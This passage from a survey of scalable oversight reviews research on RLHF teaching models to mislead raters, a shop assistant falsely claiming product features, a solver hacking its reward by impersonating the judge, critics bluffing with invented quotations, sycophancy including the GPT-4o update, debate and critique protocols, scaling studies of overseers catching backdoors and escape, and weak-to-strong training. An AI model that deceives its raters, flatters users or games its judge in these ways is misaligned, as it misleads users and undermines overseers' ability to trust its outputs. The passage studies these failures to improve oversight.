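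Better training algorithms can solve part of the problem. In tests with simulated raters, Lang and colleagues told the algorithm what the rater could see and what she would infer from it. The algorithm found the best policy in three out of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. It failed in the first CUDA case because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so the ratings can't be used to tell whether the user prefers them on or off. Real developers would also have to know what their raters believe about things the raters haven't seen.

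### Testing people before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. One task used questions from QuALITY, the story benchmark in Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, reduced to two options each. A model chose an answer and argued for it. Thirty-five reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the story and three minutes to decide which option was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The reviewers earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

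For the stories, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they noticed in a pilot that reviewers typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. Passing those tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for true correctness, and close to the 0.63 correlation between reviewers.

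| Task and trained reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | False positive rate before RLHF | False positive rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase isn't a result of the trained model failing on different questions. Reduced effort by the reviewers doesn't explain it either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

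The wrong answers were harder to catch after RLHF. Before it, an argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more convincing. The wrong programs became more tangled, so reviewers relied on tests instead of reading the code. One program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The model's attempt at the same problem before RLHF passed 58.3 percent, but its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find.

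Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the true reward, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The comparison is harder to interpret for the stories, because the true reward gave the model no reason to improve its arguments, and reviewers often found them unconvincing.

### What the re-examination found

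For about a year this was the leading evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Then Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reported serious problems in the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published at the machine learning conference ICLR. They had set out to build on the experiment and noticed that their trained models answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

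The code cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 480. In a check by Chandna and colleagues, GPT-4o classified 86 to 88 percent of the questions as no longer answerable from the remaining text. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without any of the story. Because the model being trained usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to recognise it, training could only make the arguments sound more convincing.

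Chandna and colleagues then reran the setting with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model give its reasons before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50 percent in the original experiment. The trained reward and the true reward rose together.

They also put the shortened stories and the uninformed reward model back into the new setup. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the trained reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer the questions, but not all of the original decline. The older model or the order of answer and argument may also have contributed.

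Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as part of the design, since real raters with little time don't read long documents either. This is a fair defence for the reward model, which resembles the rater in Lang and colleagues' example. It is weaker for the model being trained, because the argument about oversight concerns a model that knows more than its judge, and this model knew almost as little as its judge did.

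People accepted more wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues had trained, and this remains the only direct measurement of its kind here because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. But the story results are no longer good evidence that a sensible RLHF setup would have the same effect. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, although the other reward model for the stories had the same blind spot. The programming result is unresolved because nobody has rerun that experiment without its limits. Its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

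The critics don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. But they think the original effect sizes are probably much too high, and that the known failures in real products came from user feedback, which differs from hired raters' feedback.

### Models that could have been right

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the main criticism by giving the model the information it needs to be honest. The title borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard for their truth. In a simulated shop, an AI assistant could see the products' features, while the customer could see only the prices. The researchers varied the assistant's data on whether the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, then compared a Llama 3 model before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

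When the data showed that the product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed that it had it 11.8 percent of the time before RLHF and 67.9 percent afterwards. When the data didn't show whether the product had the feature, the rate of such claims rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent. Liang and colleagues also estimated what the assistant took to be true from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the facts, more than it had become confused about them.

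Ignorance could explain the result with the shortened stories, but not this one. However, satisfaction ratings given right after a conversation are easy to exploit, because the customer hasn't yet received the product. Collecting ratings a month later would probably reduce this exploitation. The model was also small, with 8 billion parameters, and the shop was far simpler than most real work.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with more capable models at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. A weaker Gemini model read each solution and voted on whether the final answer was correct, and its votes were the reward. The researchers had the answer key but used it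 only for measurement.

The weaker model acting as judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon overtook it. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent, then fell while its reward kept rising. The judge also became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers rewarded the same model using the answer key instead, it reached 77.3 percent, so it could have learned to solve more of the problems than it did under the judge. With an even weaker judge, accuracy began to fall sooner.

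This fits the reasoning behind the approval example, in which correct answers are the easiest way to win approval until the model runs short of ones it can easily find. A flawed judge can therefore be useful for part of training, but it is hard to know when to stop. Kenton and colleagues could see the peak because they had an answer key, whereas a developer without one would see only a rising reward. Their judge was an AI, so we can't tell from the experiment how soon training with human raters would reach the same point. Mathematical answers are also clearly right or wrong, and on tasks where answers are harder to judge, the developer might not notice the decline even afterwards.

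### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are wrong. It is probably the most familiar mistake that models learn from raters, since people often like being agreed with. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a mild preference among raters can become a strong habit in a model. In the standard mathematical description of RLHF, training changes the odds that a reply agrees with the user as follows:

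$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{\beta(r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{correct}})}$$

This version assumes that every reply agreeing with the user gets the score $r_{\text{agree}}$ and every reply correcting the user gets $r_{\text{correct}}$. The number *β* is the weight training gives to reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Suppose a model goes along with a false belief 30 percent of the time before training, and 60 percent of raters prefer the agreeing reply. The Bradley–Terry formula then scores the agreeing reply about 0.41 higher than the correction, so each unit of *β* multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. After training, the model agrees 39 percent of the time when *β* is 1, 76 percent when it is 5, and 96 percent when it is 10. With a large *β*, a 60–40 split among raters therefore produces a model that almost always agrees. If 60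 percent of raters had preferred the correction instead, training with a *β* of 10 would have cut agreement to under 1 percent.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and for each one generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. On those questions, best-of-N selection made the chosen reply more sycophantic as the number of candidates grew, while on the rest it made the reply more truthful. Training on preferences can therefore make a model worse on a large minority of questions while improving it on the others.

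They also suggest, but did not test, that the bias will be stronger when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because she may share the misconception. OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update reached all users on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

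OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. Standard tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update over their concerns, despite the good test and trial results, and chose to release it. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

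The trial with users wasn't an independent check, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks used in training. In Wen and colleagues' terms, the company trained the model on a version of human reward and then tested it for human reward. The testers noticed something because they considered the model's overall manner, not only whether they liked a particular reply.

Compared with a laboratory experiment, this is better evidence that the problem can occur in a widely used product, but weaker evidence about its cause. The update combined several changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. OpenAI thinks they together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably added to the shift. It hasn't published an experiment that separates these effects.

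OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let testers' doubts block a launch even when the figures look good. Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward by subtracting a penalty when a reply endorses a false belief. They work out the smallest penalty that would stop training from making the model more sycophantic. To apply the penalty, a developer needs an automatic detector of agreement, which is difficult to build because a reply can agree by implication or by leaving out inconvenient facts. A model trained against that detector could learn to exploit its mistakes too.

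## Helping a weaker judge with debate, critiques and decomposition

When raters reward the wrong answers, developers can give the same raters something easier to judge. A developer might ask them whether two drugs in a treatment plan interact, whether an objection to the plan is sound, or which of two AI systems is right about a disputed dose, rather than whether the whole plan is good. Other AI systems reduce the large question to a smaller one. This helps only if raters can judge the smaller question correctly and the answer is evidence about the large one.

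### Breaking a question into parts

*Iterated amplification*, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, starts with a person and a model of modest ability. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of the model and combines their answers. Developers then train the model to produce the combined answer in one step. The person repeats the process with harder questions and copies of the improved model. She only has to split questions sensibly and combine the results, so she never has to judge a finished answer to a hard question.

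In *recursive reward modelling*, which Leike and colleagues proposed the same year, the user still judges the finished work, but with the help of trained assistants. For a treatment plan, one assistant might check the doses against the patient's kidney function and another might summarise the relevant trials. Developers train each assistant on human judgements of its narrower task, which should be easier to judge than the whole plan.

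Splitting a question into smaller ones can partly solve the problem of checking negative claims, which have no short proof. For example, a plan with eight drugs contains 28 pairs. To check that no two of the drugs interact badly, helpers can examine each pair, and the overseer can look up any pair herself. But if each answer has an independent 99 percent chance of being right, all 28 will be right only 75 percent of the time. Checking pairs also misses problems that arise only when three drugs are combined, and whether the plan overlooks a better option can't be broken down into a list of checks. Combining the answers can also go wrong, for instance when several findings share a mistake, which is a particular obstacle in safety research.

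The number of parts also grows quickly. If every question splits into ten, six levels of splitting produce a million questions, far more than anyone can check.

### Debating one path through the argument

In *debate*, as Irving and colleagues proposed it, the judge has to rule on only one of those small questions. Two AI systems each answer the original question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them said the most that was true and useful. The game is zero-sum. If one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali, the argument may come down to whether a passport can arrive in time for Bali, which the judge can decide without comparing the two destinations.

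Debate relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a system does best by giving the right answer at the start, because a capable opponent would expose a wrong one.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the narrowing process with counting primes. Suppose one debater, the claimant, says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can't count them all, but she can add, and she can tell whether a small number is prime. The claimant has to divide its total between the two halves of the range, and says 15 up to 50 and 11 above. The other debater, the challenger, disputes the second half, which contains 10. The claimant then has to divide that half, and so on. After six divisions, it may be left claiming that 91 is prime, and the judge can see that 91 is 7 × 13. A range of a billion numbers would take about 30 divisions.

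A judge who checks a single system's answer can handle the problems in NP, where a "yes" has a short proof that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that debate lets a judge of the same ability settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation took longer than the age of the universe. One example is finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) considers how much of the transcript a judge must inspect and concludes that a few human judgements can be enough even for complex tasks.

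The PSPACE result assumes perfect debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who gets the final step right. Irving and colleagues treat it as an analogy. In their only experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels of each image. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when debaters chose the pixels. The debaters couldn't fake a pixel the way a debater using words can misstate the evidence.

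### Flaws that neither side can find

An honest debater with limited computing power can lose to a bad argument. Suppose a number is the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides the range where the smaller factor must lie into ten intervals, and claims that each interval contains no factor. One of these claims is false, but to say which one, the honest debater would have to find the factor, which is practically impossible. If it guesses, it will probably dispute a true claim and lose.

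This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that it arose naturally in earlier experiments. One earlier solution required debaters to write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to check, which gives up most of the advantage of debating a single path.

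In prover-estimator debate, the challenger no longer has to find the flaw. The *prover* splits its claim into parts, and the *estimator* says how likely each part is to be true. The prover then picks a part where it thinks the estimate is too high or too low and says which, and the debate continues on that part. If the prover is right about the direction, its reward increases with the size of the estimator's error. Human judgement settles the last round.

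In the factoring example, the estimator gives each of the ten claims a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover can't locate the factor either, so it will probably pick a true claim, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. After another split into ten, the error is about 1 point. The estimator also rated the number as almost certainly not prime at the start, so the prover gets very little reward for its false claim.

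Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can win against any estimator, and that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing. The first guarantee holds only if the prover can answer every part of its own argument and the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts can't greatly change the conclusion. Without stability, an estimator could defeat a true claim by slightly lowering many probabilities. The method therefore rejects some correct arguments to avoid accepting incorrect ones. A revision in July 2026 corrected the theorem's original definition of stability.

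*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler rule for the same class of problems: the challenger wins by showing that the claimant's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a claimant says that most of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, and lists 66 of them. If the claim is wrong, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of the 66 entries are false. A challenger who picks one entry at random has about a 26 percent chance of finding a false one, and ten tries would succeed 95 percent of the time. A list of only 50 papers would be too sensitive, because a single false entry would overturn the majority and the challenger might have to check all 50 to find it.

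Honesty is then the best strategy on each question, whatever the other side does, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average across questions. But if every entry needs its own supporting argument, the challenger needs more tries, because its chance of following a false path falls from about one in four to one in sixteen at the next level. Li and colleagues proved that no other protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts.

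This limit excludes some important arguments. A proof fails if any step is wrong, and a program is insecure if any part has a serious vulnerability. Mathematicians can check a proof in Lean, but many other arguments that depend on every step have no such checker.

### Debates with real judges

The theorems assume that the judge is right about the final small claim. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed experimental results. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about stories. Results improved when the debaters could see the story and the judge couldn't. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges in that setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results.

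A debater who quotes a hidden passage gives the judge new evidence, so these experiments partly tested whether debate helps judges find information. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and programming. Debate generally beat *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer. But when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

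Carro and colleagues' study had 507 human judges and covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know about, such as mirror life. About half the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. In the main conditions, each judge chose between two statements, then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned one copy that argued for an assigned side, and then chose again.

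| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning one model | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Reading a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Reading a debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three gains from debate were statistically significant. Group discussion after the debate had no further benefit, so the advantage of a group came from combining separate judgements. But guessing would score 50 percent, so some of the improvement may come from people abandoning a false belief without learning the truth.

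People judging the debates would have done far better by copying the answers of Gemini 3 Flash, a weaker model than the debaters, which chose the right statement 93 percent of the time before it saw any debate. But copying a model's answers is only safe if the model is trying to answer correctly, and debate is meant for overseers who can't assume that. People who questioned a single model assigned to one side did no better than chance.

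AI judges benefited less reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72 to 48 percent.

Human judges are also sensitive to style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Tricks such as jargon and extra length moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Liu and colleagues had kept only tricks that swayed at least one AI judge, so the average trick would probably have a smaller effect. But training a debater to win would select for effective tricks in much the same way.

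### What a critic can see and what it says

A critique is a much shorter form of debate. One model answers, another points out flaws, and the judge sees the question, the answer and the objections. The judge then has to tell sound objections from invented ones.

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that people caught about 50 percent more flaws in written summaries when they were shown a model's critiques, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recount in *FindTheFlaws*. Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could tell good answers from bad ones with how well they could explain what was wrong. The results suggested that even large models have relevant knowledge that they can't or don't express in a critique, so a judge who relies on critiques won't benefit from that knowledge.

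Some knowledge may be hard to put into words. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a model that has to argue for the most likely next word in a document. Its best guess may depend on many statistical patterns that it can't list. In a debate, it might do better by choosing a less likely word that is easier to defend.

The final version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), provides a way to measure the difference between spotting a flaw and explaining it. It contains five sets of long solutions, in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, most with experts' notes on the errors in the flawed ones. Models had to say whether a solution was flawed and identify the error. On science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognizing flawed solutions but worse at identifying the errors.

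On medical questions, the best model identified the experts' error in 80 percent of flawed solutions, while a clinician working alone identified it in 34 percent. The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. These cases matter because a judge who rejects a wrong answer for a bad reason looks as successful as one who understood the error. The best model found the faulty reasoning in 40 percent of these arguments and human experts found it in 26 percent, though the experts often disagreed about what the fault was. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

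### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic is useful. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and the same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also assessed solutions defended only by the model that wrote them.

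The table gives the gain in F1 points from adding a critic. F1 is a score out of 100 that reflects both wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Stronger model and judge | Gain from critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
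| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. False positive rates fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong answers, and the judge often just summarised the critic's opinion. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The gain for the first pairing also halved to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

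A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds changed few verdicts. The judges who benefited ended up within 3 points of the critic's own score, so a developer could have copied the critic's verdict with much the same result. Copying would be risky if the critic had a reason to mislead, but Elasky and colleagues let both sides argue for whatever they thought was right.

### Training against a critic

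Critics do have a reason to mislead when developers reward them for winning. Kenton and colleagues studied this by adding a critic to the training in the mathematics experiment where a model's accuracy fell as it learned to exploit a weaker judge. The same model alternated between writing solutions and arguing against them, and the critic's reward rose as the solver's fell.

With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, about two points higher than without it. This closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge's votes and training on the answer key. More usefully, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, so a developer without an answer key wouldn't have needed to guess when to stop. Without the critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60 percent of the way through training it did so in almost every answer.

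The improvement depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

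When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, critics bluffed and made up quotations. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge had reached with a single critique. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from replies, but they hadn't trained their critics to win, so replies may have had less to correct.

Kenton and colleagues also found a similar gap to the one Saunders and colleagues had noticed. A critic trained with the answer key learned to classify solutions accurately, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the right verdict. The critic could evidently learn to recognise correct solutions, so the difficulty lay in persuading the weaker judge.

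### Specialists who only rule things out

Yin and colleagues do not need one judge who can follow the whole dispute, because each specialist only rules out options in her own field.

With four options per question, an AI that avoids the rejected option 90 percent of the time is right about 70 percent of the time. A correct answer never matches a rejected option, while a wrong one matches it a third of the time, so 10 matches in 100 questions imply 30 wrong answers. With *K* options and an avoidance rate of *q*,

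$$\text{estimated accuracy} = (K-1)q - (K-2)$$

Each rejection is less informative when there are more options. An error of one percentage point in *q* changes the accuracy estimate by three points with four options and by 15 points with 16. Yin and colleagues tried the method on Japanese financial reports. The AI had to pick each company's industry from 16 options and was right about a fifth of the time. At that accuracy, a developer needs around 70 rejections to learn as much as from one ordinary label. On a set of about 3,300 reports, the method gave an estimate of 27 percent, compared with 22 percent from a sample of ordinary labels. For medical abstracts, the two estimates were 69 and 70 percent.

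The same signal guided an automatic search for better ways of combining AI models, and the resulting workflows beat ones that people had designed. But Yin and colleagues generated the rejections from known answers rather than collecting them from specialists, so the experiments don't show how much specialists' mistakes would matter. The method also needs a complete list of possible answers, each belonging to one field. A developer can use it to learn that a system is right 70 percent of the time, but not which answers to accept.

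### As the gap widens

Most of these experiments test only one gap in capability between judge and system. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated what happens as that gap grows. They had language models of varying strength play four games in which an overseer tries to stop another model from deceiving it or escaping control. They measured strength with Elo, the chess rating system in which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games out of eleven.

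| Game | Overseer's task | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The figures are for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Engels and colleagues chose the number of steps that gave the best odds, but every step has to succeed. Three steps that each work 90 percent of the time will all succeed only 73 percent of the time. With gaps larger than 400 points, success fell further in all four games.

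Debate did best partly because stronger models became better judges without becoming much better at misleading judges. In the code game, by contrast, stronger models improved more as attackers than as overseers, mainly because they wrote more backdoors that worked. Although debate did best, its 51.7 percent is a weak result because a judge who guesses between two sides is right half the time. The result also depends on the assumption that the debaters oppose each other and don't cooperate to deceive the judge.

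The size of the gap is also uncertain. Engels and colleagues measured general strength with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the chatbot answers they prefer. If people become worse at recognising good answers from stronger models, those ratings will measure how far ahead the models are less accurately.

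## Training a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Debate and critiques are meant to improve the overseer's verdicts. In *weak-to-strong training*, a stronger model is trained on the flawed verdicts in the hope that it will learn the intended task despite the mistakes. Suppose a trainee sorts X-rays into fractures and healthy bones, gets many wrong, and hands both piles to an experienced radiologist without explanation. She would probably realize that the piles were meant to separate fractures from healthy bones, and sort the next batch better than the trainee. But she might instead conclude that she was supposed to sort X-rays as the trainee does, mistakes included.

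### The procedure and its score

Nobody could test this on a superhuman model in 2023, so Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI let a small language model stand in for the human overseer. The experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* has three steps:

1. Train a small model, the *weak supervisor* or teacher, on correct answers to a task. Then have it label new examples, some of which it gets wrong.
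2. Train a large model, the *student*, on those labels. The student never sees the correct answers.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*, an estimate of what the student could have achieved.

*Performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is the share of the distance from teacher to ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

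If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the student 72 percent and the ceiling model 90 percent, the student has gained 12 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 0.4. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it matched the ceiling model despite the bad labels.

A high PGR doesn't always mean that the weak labels taught the student much, because a large model may beat its teacher before training on them. In one experiment in *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), the teacher answered 52.6 percent of general knowledge questions correctly, the untrained student 79.4 percent and the ceiling model 87.0 percent. The untrained student would already have a PGR of 0.78. The paper uses a stricter measure, which counts only improvement over the untrained student.

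### What OpenAI found in 2023

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, and on chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best first move. The third task was to predict which of two ChatGPT replies human raters preferred, as a reward model does in RLHF.

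| Task | PGR with ordinary training on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often over 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, sometimes over 0.4 when the gap was small | Training a series of models, each labelling data for the next |
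| Raters' preferences | About 0.1, and almost never over 0.2 | First training the student to predict the text of the replies, without the ratings |

The confidence reward had the largest effect. It rewards the student for keeping a high-confidence answer that differs from the label. On language questions, it raised the typical PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the weakest teacher supervised the largest student, but it slightly hurt smaller students. No method worked on every task. Using a series of models, for example, helped in chess but not with raters' preferences.

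The poor result on preferences matters most for oversight, because RLHF depends on a reward model. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. Even a perfect PGR on this task would have limited meaning, because the "correct" answers were the raters' own choices, including their mistakes. The experiment also did not include reinforcement learning, so it couldn't show whether an assistant trained against such a reward model would learn to exploit it.

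### Why a student can beat its teacher

A student may already know the answers from pretraining, in which case the labels only need to show it which question to answer. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using copies of two language models saved at different points in pretraining, 154 of one and 317 of the other. They trained each copy on labels from a much smaller model to judge which replies were more helpful or harmless. The earliest copies did not outperform the smaller model. Later copies did, and then the gains levelled off.

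Yao and colleagues also measured how easily a simple classifier could read the right judgement from a copy's internal activations before the weak-label training. This measure predicted the student's success better than the usual measure of pretraining progress did, which fits the idea that the labels draw out something the model has already learned.

A student can also outperform its teacher because some mistakes are hard to learn. If the trainee misreads X-rays when he is tired, nothing in the images indicates which ones he got wrong, so a rule for detecting fractures is much simpler than one that reproduces his mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller students did, even though larger models have more capacity to memorise them.

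Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this into a theorem. They call the student's average squared disagreement with its teacher's labels the *misfit*, and proved that under certain conditions

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit}$$

For example, suppose rent in a town is exactly £500 per room. The teacher's estimates are £30 too high for flats with one or four rooms and £10 too low for flats with two or three. The student can learn only straight-line rules, so it picks the line closest to the teacher's estimates.

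| Rooms | True rent | Teacher's label | Student's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £500 | £530 | £510 |
| 2 | £1,000 | £990 | £1,010 |
| 3 | £1,500 | £1,490 | £1,510 |
| 4 | £2,000 | £2,030 | £2,010 |

The teacher's average squared error is 500. The student's estimates differ from the teacher's by £20 on every flat, an average squared difference of 400, and the student's own average squared error is 100. The student fits a straight line, which can't reproduce the irregular part of the teacher's error but does reproduce its £10 overestimate.

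The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Of the rules the student could learn, training picks the one closest to the teacher's labels. If the truth is also among those rules, the lines from the student's rule to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the squared distance from student to teacher plus the squared distance from student to truth.

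This result requires the student's possible rules to form a *convex* set, meaning that a blend of any two is also a rule it could learn. The set is convex when developers train only a network's last layer, but generally not when they train the whole network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result from numerical estimates to classification, with an extra error term when the set isn't convex.

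If the student can't represent the truth, some of its disagreement with the teacher may be the student's own mistake. This may limit the theorem's value to a developer, even though she can measure misfit without knowing any correct answers. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs two situations with the same inputs, labels and trained students. The student's squared error is 3 lower than its teacher's in one situation and 1 higher in the other. A developer couldn't determine which situation she was in from any amount of unlabelled data. In the linear models the paper studies, she can determine this with a limited number of correct labels.

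*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) raises another objection, that assuming the student can represent the truth doesn't explain why a larger student is usually needed. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), other theories attribute weak-to-strong generalization to the student's greater capacity, limits on how closely it can fit the labels, or stopping its training early. These explanations could all be right in different cases.

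### When the student copies the mistakes

The £10 overestimate in the rent example persists after training because it is easy to learn, as a teacher's systematic mistakes tend to be. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) gives sycophancy as an example: "agree with the user" is a simple rule that accounts for a lot of flawed feedback, so a model trained on that feedback readily learns it.

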